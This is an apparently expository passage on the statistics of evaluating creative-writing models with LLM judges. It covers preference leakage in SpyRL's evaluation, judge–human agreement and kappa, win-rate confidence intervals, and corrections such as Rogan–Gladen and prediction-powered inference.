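SpyRL's evaluation includes a clear case of possible leakage, because GPT-4o judged a model trained on GPT-4o's own scores. Wang and colleagues trained two rival models on rubric-based scores from an outside model, GPT-4o for one and Qwen3.5-27B for the other. GPT-4o then compared both rivals' stories with SpyRL's. The table gives SpyRL's overall win rates.

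| SpyRL's opponent | WritingPrompts | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Qwen3.5-27B's scores | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Trained on GPT-4o's scores | 48.9% | 48.2% |

The rival that learned from GPT-4o did 10.4 points better against SpyRL on one prompt set and 8.0 points better on the other. It also did better on novelty, emotion, coherence and consistency on both sets.

One explanation is that GPT-4o's scores track quality more closely than Qwen3.5-27B's do. Training on them should then produce better stories, which any competent judge should prefer. The other is that the rival learned GPT-4o's particular preferences, and GPT-4o then favoured its stories for matching them. Both explanations predict these results, and both could be partly true. The ratings on the four qualities can't show how much each explanation contributes, because GPT-4o supplied those as well.

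Having Qwen3.5-27B and an unrelated model judge the same stories would help to separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o is the better teacher, its student should stay ahead with every judge. If leakage explains the gap, the lead should shrink with the unrelated judge, and Qwen3.5-27B might prefer its own student. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as a second judge, but only to compare SpyRL with its starting models. Their human raters compared SpyRL with its starting model, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, so neither comparison included the rubric-trained models' stories.

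If GPT-4o is a better teacher and an impartial judge, SpyRL roughly matches a model trained on expensive outside scores, but SpyRL may be ahead if GPT-4o favored its own student. However, the rubric-trained models had only 50 training iterations, against 100 for SpyRL, and might have done better with more, so the near-tie doesn't support a firm ranking either way.

### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to combine verdicts from judges of several model families. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* and found that a diverse panel could outperform a single judge. Averaging also dilutes family preference. If one of four judges adds 7 points to a related model's win rate and the other three are neutral, the average rises by less than 2 points.

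The choice of judges can still change the result of a comparison. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of judges from four model families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the competitors. The result changed for 18.5% of comparisons, though ordinary disagreement between judges may explain some of these changes. The 6.7-point family effect is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2 top ten they examined. A panel's results are therefore easier to interpret if researchers report each judge's verdicts as well as the average.

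Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which Awuni and colleagues cite, makes this point in its title. Averaging also can't remove a bias that every judge shares, such as a preference for AI-written stories over human ones, which the next section covers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives a simple example of a shared bias. Judges' ratings of how wordy a model was had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

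The most direct precaution against preference leakage is to use one judge for training and an unrelated one for evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this with judges from the Yi and Llama families, but acknowledges that both probably learned from much of the same web text, so they may share preferences even though neither trained on the other's verdicts. Detecting a preference that all available judges share requires human raters.

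## How well do judges agree with people?

Agreement depends heavily on which people a judge is compared with. On one set of news summaries, a judge's scores matched those of three experts fairly well but were almost unrelated to those of five crowdworkers. On stories, published agreement rates range from 40% to about 90%. GPT-4o seems to agree closely with the human raters of SpyRL's stories, but a judge that always chose SpyRL would have agreed with them nearly as often.

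### How far people agree with one another

Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can match them. Suppose that, for every pair of stories, each reader has an 80% chance of preferring the one that most readers prefer. Two readers then agree on 68% of pairs, both siding with the majority on 64% and both going against it on 4%. A perfect judge, which always picks the majority's choice, would agree with a single reader only 80% of the time, but with the majority vote of three readers about 90% of the time. Adding raters can therefore raise a judge's agreement without any change in the judge.

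*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 91.6% agreement between people on 100 samples and 89.9% agreement between people and the judge. On measures of diversity, where people agreed less, the judge agreed with their combined verdict slightly better than they agreed with one another.

Individual ratings of stories can be much noisier. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had three volunteers rate 100 short stories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as craft and originality. Two raters gave the same score only 30% to 39% of the time, and on average they differed by about a point. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.23 for craft and 0.04 for originality.

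Averages of these ratings were still informative. Half of the stories came from models given all their instructions at once, and half from the same models given them one at a time. The stories from models given everything at once averaged about half a point higher on structure, a difference too large to be chance.

Some agreement is always luck. If two raters each prefer a new model on 90% of prompts, for unrelated reasons, they will still agree on 82% of prompts (81% where both prefer it and 1% where neither does). Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

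kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two raters agreed on 91% of prompts, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Raters can therefore agree on a high percentage of prompts but have only a modest kappa when one model wins most of the comparisons, as SpyRL does.

### One judge and two panels

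For SummEval, the collection of news summaries mentioned earlier, a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers each scored the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) had Qwen2.5 models score the summaries and compared their scores with each panel's. The table gives the correlations for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

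| Scores compared | Range over the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.43–0.61 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03–0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.01–0.07 |
| One expert and the other experts | 0.60–0.93 |
| One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | 0.61–0.63 |

Each crowdworker's scores predicted the others' well, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the low agreement with the crowdworkers either. From the smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never passed 0.06.

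Narayanan also measured how much the ratings depended on which of 16 systems had written the summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The choice of news article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores. They may have been reacting to the article more than to the summary, though Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. Their scores are useless for comparing systems because they hardly depend on which system wrote the summary.

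A developer who used this judge could truthfully report an average correlation with people of 0.55 or of 0.04, depending on which panel of raters they used. Both panels would pass the usual check on human ratings, which is whether the raters are consistent with one another. So anyone who claims that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to say which humans, and preferably show that those humans' ratings distinguish between the systems being compared.

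The experts weren't necessarily right. They rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see one another's first scores. Narayanan quotes SummEval's alphas, which measure agreement, as 0.41 for the experts' first round, 0.71 for their second, and 0.49 for the crowdworkers. Before the experts saw one another's scores, they agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did. In the second round, they may have corrected careless mistakes or moved toward one another's opinions.

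A similar split between panels appears in machine translation. Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked translation systems substantially differently, and that some automatic measures were closer to the professionals.

### Reddit votes as a measure of good fiction

Few studies can afford expert ratings of thousands of stories. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) instead used votes from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Their test has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The researchers excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. They kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes was posted later, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes.

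The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 60% and 58%. Fein and colleagues also trained small reward models on another 43,827 pairs from the forum, and the best one scored 78%.

Length could have inflated all these figures. In the pairs as first collected, the longer story was the more popular one 65% of the time, so a program that always chose the longer story would have scored 65%. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until the longer story was the more popular one only half the time. A judge's 73% on these balanced pairs is therefore more impressive than 73% would be on pairs not balanced for length.

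The trained models' advantage is harder to interpret, because they may be better judges of fiction or may have learned what this forum's users like. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote for social as well as literary reasons.

One experiment tested whether a reward model's learned preferences carried over to stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The two models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst of each 64, and 10 to 13 crowdworkers compared the two. They preferred the reward model's top pick 57% of the time and the other story 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

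That last result matters more for self-improvement than the 73%, because tests of self-improving models also compare one AI-written story with another. A judge can do well on pairs of human stories that differ in popularity and still fail on pairs of AI-written stories.

### Close pairs

More recent judges have also done poorly when the differences are mainly a matter of taste. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench in its test, LongJudgeBench. The pairs are long pieces of creative writing in Chinese or English. Experts chose the piece they preferred in each pair, based on qualities such as style, creativity and emotional effect.

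The judges agreed with the experts between 51% and 64% of the time, with a mean of 58%. GPT-5.2 agreed 53% of the time. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, had the highest agreement of any judge when it reasoned before answering. Giving the judges a list of criteria did not change the average.

The lowest agreement on stories comes from a second test by Singh and colleagues. They took 30 pairs of stories, each pair written by one model, and had one person compare each pair on a five-step scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better", with a tie in the middle. The judge agreed with that person on the direction of the preference for 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than reversals, was 0.078, barely above chance.

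On the more objective question of which story followed its instructions better, agreement was 63% and the weighted kappa was 0.544. The judge could evidently read and compare the stories, but it disagreed with the raters about which was better written.

The 40% is rough because it comes from only 30 pairs, and the true rate could easily be 25% or 55%. A tie counts as a third possible answer, so chance agreement is lower than in a choice between two stories. Only one person rated each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from that person's unusual taste.

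Automated judges did much better in the same study's other test, in which three people scored each story separately. The judges' scores correlated with the average human score at between 0.44 (originality) and 0.63 (structure). Averaging three people's scores removes some of their individual quirks. The 100 stories also came from six models of very unequal ability, so a judge could get a good correlation just by telling strong models from weak ones, which doesn't help when both stories in a pair come from the same model.

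*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) offers more direct evidence that agreement depends on how close the choice is, although the task was to pick which of two stories was more similar to a third, not which was better. The judge and the human raters stated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the judge gave a 5 and the person a 4 or 5, they agreed at least 94% of the time. When the judge gave a 2 or 3, agreement was no better than chance. A single agreement rate therefore depends as much on the mix of easy and hard pairs as on the judge.

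### Scores instead of comparisons

Judges that score one story at a time may also give nearly everything full marks. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a judge, a large open model, rate 200 short stories without telling either who had written them. Half the stories came from Reddit users and half from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average scores out of 5 on some of the eleven qualities they rated.

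| Quality | People, on human stories | People, on AI stories | Judge, on human stories | Judge, on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups about equally. The only statistically clear differences were in authenticity and elaboration, where people slightly favored the AI stories. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story a perfect 5, so those scores couldn't distinguish a better AI writer from a worse one.

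The judge did vary its scores for human stories, but they had little relation to people's scores. The rank correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, followed by 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Tutone and colleagues describe the judge's preference as self-preference, but the AI stories came from five models, so "a general preference for AI prose" describes it better. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a judge instead scored human-written plot summaries higher than AI-written ones, with averages of 2.69 and 2.02 out of 5. The criteria were setup, logic, development and originality. The result might differ because the AI plots came from older models or because the criteria covered plot instead of prose.

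A win rate avoids the problem of full marks, because the judge has to choose between two stories even if it would give both a 5. The findings of Tutone and colleagues are therefore a stronger warning about scoring, and about comparing models with human writers, than about comparing two models. But if the judge considers both stories perfect, that choice may still be close to arbitrary.

Ratings can also make a judge look better than it is. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) had three graduate students rate 80 stories. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.83 for creativity and 0.88 for how well the story related to its proverb, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro joined as a fourth rater, the reliability was 0.83 for overall quality and 0.87 for relatedness. Most of that reliability comes from the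 students agreeing with one another. Three people who reach 0.83 on their own would still reach about 0.64 with a fourth rater who scored at random. Gemini did much better than a random rater, but its correlation with the students would be a fairer measure.

### Consistent judges can still disagree with people

Developers sometimes check a judge by having it score the same answer more than once. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each. Llama repeated its score exactly for 97% of the answers and Qwen for 92%, but the judges' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine human raters.

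Tiwari's human raters agreed almost completely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters. That is far higher than in the other studies here, probably because the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, and only a fifth of the questions asked for writing. Still, disagreement among the raters explains little of the poor match between judge and human ratings.

As the JudgeBench results showed, a judge that is consistent across order swaps can still judge poorly. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 reversed its choice on only 11% of the creative-writing pairs when the two pieces changed places, but agreed with the experts 56% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its choice on 62% of pairs and agreed with the experts 58% of the time.

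The published figures can also be used to estimate how often each judge agreed with the experts when it made the same choice in both orders. Chen and colleagues averaged accuracy over the two orders, so a pair on which the judge reversed its choice counts as half right. If no verdicts were ties or failures, DeepSeek agreed with the experts on about 72% of the pairs where it was consistent, and Kimi on about 57%. A judge that often contradicts itself may therefore be the more accurate one on the pairs where it is consistent, which is another reason to report ties.

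Lu and colleagues tested a creativity judge that gave the same verdict in all three runs only 40% of the time. Small changes to the prompt also changed its verdicts.

### Weaknesses of human raters

Most of these studies treat the human verdict as the correct answer, but it can come from a questionable source. Lu and colleagues labelled their human-written plots creative and their AI-written ones uncreative, and used similar rules for problem-solving and research ideas. When they showed graduate students 30 pairs from each of the three fields, the students picked the example labelled creative 73% of the time. A judge that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the students about a quarter of the time.

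Paid crowdworkers, unpaid volunteers, doctoral students and Reddit voters also want different things from a story, and they may not resemble a model's eventual users. Raters who share a background may agree because of it. The SummEval crowdworkers show in a different way that consistent ratings can measure the wrong thing.

Adding people to a panel can't remove a preference that its members share, such as one for length or ornate description, and the same is true of a panel of judges. That preference may be the right thing to measure if the developer's product has to please those readers, but it may be an error if the developer is making a claim about literary quality.

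### What SpyRL's human evaluation supports

Wang and colleagues had ten doctoral students judge SpyRL's stories, using 200 prompts from WritingPrompts and 200 from WritingBench. For each prompt, a student ranked four anonymous stories, one each from the untrained Qwen3-4B and the versions trained with R-Zero, Absolute Zero and SpyRL. SpyRL won a comparison if its story ranked above the other model's. The table gives SpyRL's overall win rates from the students' rankings and from the main evaluation, where GPT-4o was the judge.

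| SpyRL's opponent | WritingPrompts: students | WritingPrompts: GPT-4o | WritingBench: students | WritingBench: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (starting model) | 80.0% | 81.3% | 85.0% | 75.1% |
| R-Zero | 78.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 75.0% |
| Absolute Zero | 74.0% | 75.6% | 72.0% | 71.1% |

The students liked SpyRL's stories about as much as GPT-4o did on one prompt set and more on the other, and they ranked the three opponents in the same order as GPT-4o did. Like Gemini's verdicts, these results suggest that SpyRL's advantage isn't just a quirk of GPT-4o.

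The main gap is that nobody knows how much the students agreed with one another. The ten students took 40 prompts each, which covers all 400 prompts with one student per prompt. This fits the 30 published percentages across five qualities, which are all multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with one ranking for each of 200 prompts. With no prompt shared between students, Wang and colleagues couldn't have calculated an agreement rate.

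Random disagreement probably didn't create SpyRL's lead, because careless or inconsistent ranking pulls a win rate toward 50%. A preference the students shared, such as one for longer stories, could have contributed, and Wang and colleagues don't report how long the four models' stories were. Each student also had to read 160 stories (four for each of 40 prompts), which is at least 48,000 words if the stories were the 300 to 500 words that SpyRL's training game asks for.

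Wang and colleagues then checked GPT-4o's votes against the students' choices. For overall quality, 91.0% of GPT-4o's votes for SpyRL matched the student's choice (precision), and GPT-4o matched 93.8% of the students' votes for SpyRL (recall). The researchers conclude that GPT-4o reliably approximates human preferences.

Precision and recall ignore the pairs on which GPT-4o and the student both rejected SpyRL's story, and a judge can easily score well on them when SpyRL usually wins. If the students preferred SpyRL on 80% of pairs, a judge that always chose SpyRL without reading the stories would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%.

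The same assumption makes it possible to reconstruct the full set of results. For 400 pairs, rounded to the nearest ten, they would be:

| | GPT-4o chose SpyRL | GPT-4o didn't choose SpyRL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student preferred SpyRL | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| Student preferred the baseline | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 330 | 70 | 400 |

GPT-4o and the students agree on 350 of the 400 pairs, or 87.5%. But two raters with these preferences would agree on 69.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.875 − 0.695) / (1 − 0.695), or about 0.59. The judge that always answered "SpyRL" would agree on 80% and have a kappa of 0. GPT-4o is much better than that judge, but its agreement with the students is moderate, much weaker than it appears from the 91.0% and 93.8%.

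Agreement is weaker in the second row. When a student preferred the baseline's story, GPT-4o agreed only about 63% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because GPT-4o could also declare a tie, and ties were presumably counted in the same column as votes for the baseline.

The 80% is an assumption, because Wang and colleagues don't give the counts or say which opponents the check included. If the check covered all three, the students preferred SpyRL 78.3% of the time on average, which gives a kappa of about 0.63 and 66% agreement on the pairs where the students preferred the other story. If it covered only the starting model, the average was 82.5%, kappa falls to about 0.53, and agreement on those pairs falls to 56%.

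GPT-4o's mistakes largely cancel out in this case. It missed 20 of SpyRL's wins and added 30 that the students didn't give, so its win rate of 82.5% is close to their 80%. They wouldn't cancel so neatly for a method that people considered no better than its baseline, since GPT-4o would have fewer real wins to miss and more chances to add false ones. (The next section explains how to correct a win rate for errors like these.)

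Precision and recall also imply that GPT-4o chose SpyRL about 3% more often than the students did. In the published win rates, the gap is smaller on WritingPrompts, and on WritingBench GPT-4o chose SpyRL less often than the students did. The published GPT-4o rates may come from more prompts than the students read, or may count ties differently.

The most important open question is whether GPT-4o agrees with the students as well as they agree with one another. Wang and colleagues could have answered it by having two or three students rank the stories for the same 50 prompts. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.59 would be excellent if the students reached only 0.5 with one another, but disappointing if they reached 0.8. The students also ranked only stories from the smaller model, so the win rates for SpyRL's summaries come entirely from GPT-4o and Gemini.

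## How large must a difference be before it counts?

With 300 prompts, a win rate usually has to differ from 50% by at least 2.5 to 6 points, depending mostly on the number of ties, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using more prompts reduces this margin but doesn't correct a judge's bias toward one side, which can shift a win rate by ten points or more.

### The standard error of a win rate

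A different set of prompts would give a slightly different win rate, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. If ties get half credit and w, t and l are the shares of wins, ties and losses among N prompts, the win rate is w + t/2, and

variance = w + t/4 − (w + t/2)² = ¼ × [(w + l) − (w − l)²]

standard error = √(variance / N)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured win rate. If researchers repeated the evaluation many times with new prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the win rate over all such prompts.

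If a model wins 40% of 300 prompts, ties 35% and loses 25%, its win rate is 57.5%. The variance is 0.157 and the standard error is 2.3 points, so the interval is 57.5% plus or minus 4.5 points. For an evenly matched pair with no ties, the margin would be 5.7 points.

Ties narrow the interval because half a point is never far from the average, though they also pull the win rate toward 50%.

The same arithmetic gives the number of prompts a test needs. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference four times out of five, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. To tell 55% from 50% without ties,

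N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The 0.5 and 0.497 are the standard deviations of a single result at true win rates of 50% and 55%, respectively. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes only about 190 prompts, but detecting 52% takes about 4,900. With 300 prompts, a test would detect a true win rate of 55% only about 40% of the time.

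### SERL's results with intervals

The counts that Ou and colleagues publish are enough to calculate intervals for SERL's 300-prompt tests.

| Comparison | Wins / ties / losses | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL against starting model, summaries | 120 / 137 / 43 | 62.8% | 58.9–66.7% |
| SERL against starting model, stories | 78 / 213 / 9 | 61.5% | 58.7–64.3% |
| SERL against Online-DPO, summaries | 86 / 159 / 55 | 55.2% | 51.3–59.0% |
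| SERL against Online-DPO, stories | 31 / 241 / 28 | 50.5% | 48.0–53.0% |
| SERL against Qwen3-32B, summaries | 77 / 162 / 61 | 52.7% | 48.8–56.5% |
| SERL against Qwen3-32B, stories | 21 / 238 / 41 | 46.7% | 44.1–49.2% |
| SERL without order swaps against full SERL, stories | 22 / 248 / 30 | 48.7% | 46.3–51.0% |

SERL's gains over its starting model are far too large to be due to chance. SERL is even with Online-DPO on stories but ahead on summaries. Someone who ignored the ties on summaries would get a margin of error of 5.6 points instead of 3.8 and wrongly conclude that chance could explain the lead.

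Ou and colleagues write that SERL slightly surpasses the much larger Qwen3-32B on summaries and has only a small disadvantage on stories. The disadvantage is better supported than the lead, because the interval for summaries includes 50% and the one for stories doesn't. Chance could also explain why the version trained without order swaps did slightly worse on stories, but that version clearly lost on summaries (42.5%).

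### What the interval leaves out

Two training runs of the same method produce different models, and testing one model can't show how much the runs differ. If SERL's win rate against Online-DPO on summaries varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error would grow from 3.8 to 5.5 points, and the interval would include 50% again. The 2 points are only an illustration, because Ou and colleagues report one result for each method. They did repeat the main experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, where SERL had win rates of 56.0% on summaries and 57.8% on stories against the starting model. This makes a lucky run a less likely explanation for SERL's gains, but the size of the variation between runs is still unknown.

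Using the test prompts to choose the best checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) tends to inflate its score, because the choice favors lucky checkpoints. If six equally good checkpoints had independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because all six are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are partly shared. This probably matters little for SERL. Ou and colleagues tested six SERL checkpoints on summaries, but the win rate rose at every one and the main result they report isn't the highest. Choosing the checkpoint on separate prompts avoids the problem.

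The formula also assumes that prompts are unrelated. Suppose 300 prompts come in 60 groups of five on the same subject, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error is then 34% larger than the formula gives, as if there were 167 unrelated prompts. A common remedy is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score each time and measures the spread of the scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used each prompt as a group because it had several related outputs. In SpyRL's human evaluation, the natural group is the student, since one student's unusual taste could affect the results for 40 prompts.

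The interval already includes most of the randomness in the models' outputs and the judge's verdicts. Each prompt gets a fresh output from each model and fresh judge calls, so their randomness adds to the spread between prompts. The interval doesn't include the effects of changes that apply to every prompt at once, such as a new version of the judge or a reworded instruction.

Averaging repeated calls to the judge reduces the effect of its randomness, and some answers need more repeats than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, first had a judge score every answer a few times, then used the remaining calls on the answers whose average scores were still most uncertain. This needed almost half as many calls to reach the same worst-case error. They wanted an accurate score for every answer, so the saving might be smaller for an average such as a win rate.

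Judging each pair twice doesn't double the sample, because both verdicts are about the same two texts. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the second verdict adds no information, and treating SERL's 600 verdicts as independent would shrink the margin for an even match from 5.7 points to 4.0. If the judge often contradicts itself, the same mistake can make the margin too wide. For SERL's stories against Online-DPO, it would give 4.0 points instead of 2.5. Combining the two verdicts into one result per prompt before calculating the standard error avoids both problems.

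### Random and systematic judge errors

The intervals so far describe only what the judge would prefer on other prompts. Estimating what people would prefer also requires accounting for the judge's mistakes.

Suppose people prefer a model's output on 60% of prompts, and the judge matches them 75% of the time, whichever output they prefer. The judge gives the model 75% of its 60 real wins in every 100 prompts, which is 45, and wrongly gives it 25% of the baseline's 40, which is 10. The true 60% therefore appears as 55%. In general, for a judge with accuracy a,

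judge's win rate = 50% + (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

As long as the judge is right more than half the time, random error of this kind can't put the worse model ahead on average, but it makes the difference harder to detect. In this example, detecting it would take about 190 prompts with a perfect judge and about 780 with a judge that is right 75% of the time.

Systematic error is more dangerous because adding prompts doesn't reduce it. A judge might recognize 90% of the model's real wins but only 70% of the baseline's, perhaps because it is biased toward the model's style. If the two models are equally good, each really wins 50 of every 100 comparisons. The judge would credit the model with 45 of its own wins and 15 of the baseline's, for a measured win rate of 60%. The 95% interval would be 54.5% to 65.5% with 300 prompts and 59.4% to 60.6% with 30,000. Both intervals exclude the true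 win rate of 50%.

### Correcting a win rate with the judge's hit rates

If researchers know how often the judge recognizes each side's real wins, they can reverse the calculation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected win rate = (p + h_b − 1) / (h_m + h_b − 1)

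Here p is the model's win rate according to the judge. The hit rates h_m and h_b are the shares of the model's and the baseline's real wins, respectively, that the judge labels correctly. If h_m is 90% and h_b is 70%, a judged win rate of 57% corresponds to a real win rate of (0.57 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.60, or 45%, so the model actually lost to the baseline.

The size and direction of the correction depend on the win rate itself. This judge overstates any true win rate below 75% and understates any above it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two review comments were similar. The judge was right on 87.1% of similar pairs and 96.8% of the rest. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 6% to 3.3% but leaves one of 20% unchanged.

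Researchers have to estimate the hit rates from pairs that people have labelled, and the division in the correction enlarges any error in those estimates. The same labels could instead be used to estimate the human win rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than this direct estimate. If the two hit rates are equal, they must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise, even with unlimited judge verdicts. At 90%, the correction is more precise for true win rates between about 17% and 83%.

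None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and a tenth of the Chatbot Arena pairs labelled, the correction still removed most of the bias in the estimated win rates of six older models, bringing them closer to the human rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

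Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) derived a similar condition in *Noisy but Valid* for tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They also proved that estimating the hit rates always gives a test less power than knowing them in advance.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines many judge verdicts with a small human-labelled sample, but it doesn't need separate hit rates. It measures how far off the judge's win rate is on the labelled pairs, then subtracts that error from the judge's win rate on the others:

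estimate = judge on unlabelled pairs − (judge on labelled pairs − people on labelled pairs)

Suppose the judge prefers a model's answer in 57% of 2,000 unlabelled pairs. On 200 labelled pairs, the judge prefers it in 58% and people prefer it in 47%. The judge's figure is 11 points too high on the labelled pairs, so the corrected estimate of the model's win rate is 57 − 11 = 46%.

A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict people's choices poorly:

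estimate = people on labelled pairs + λ × (judge on unlabelled pairs − judge on labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The table shows what each method would give on average, assuming a true win rate of 45%, judge hit rates of 90% and 70%, 2,000 unlabelled pairs and 200 labelled ones.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
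| Judge alone | 57% | ±2.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 45% | ±6.9 points |
| Hit-rate correction | 45% | ±9.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 45% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 45% | ±5.6 points |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but it is also the only method that gives the wrong answer. The tuned method makes the 200 human labels about as informative as 300.

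*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering holds generally for large samples. For win-or-lose verdicts, no method that relies on the same assumptions is more precise than the tuned version, and the plain version is more precise than the hit-rate correction unless the judge is perfect.

Another test of the methods used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the methods could use only a tenth of the 414 to 494 human votes on each pair of models. Both judges were weak on the Qwen comparison. GPT-5.2, for example, recognized 64% of Claude's wins and 50% of Qwen's, which is not much better than guessing.

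In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate across 1,000 random choices of labelled votes. The tuned method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The hit-rate correction's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100. The ordinary formula would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so these judges seem to have added little or no precision.

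Unlike the hit-rate correction, prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true win rate differs between the labelled pairs and the test, as Lee and colleagues show. The rates might differ if researchers reuse labels from an older dataset. Choosing the labelled pairs at random from the test itself prevents the bias.

### When the correction fails

The hit-rate correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labelled pairs as on the test. This often isn't true, because hit rates depend on how close the two answers are in quality. In Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 picked the better answer 66.3% of the time when the difference was small and 94.1% of the time when it was large. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) adds that a judge's mistakes on clearly unequal pairs reveal more about its general quality than its mistakes on close pairs, which reveal little.

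Hit rates measured on easy pairs therefore correct the win rate too little when the test compares successive versions of one model. For example, if a judge is right 66% of the time when comparing successive versions, a true win rate of 60% appears as 53.2%. Correcting it with hit rates of 90% from easy pairs raises it only to 54%.

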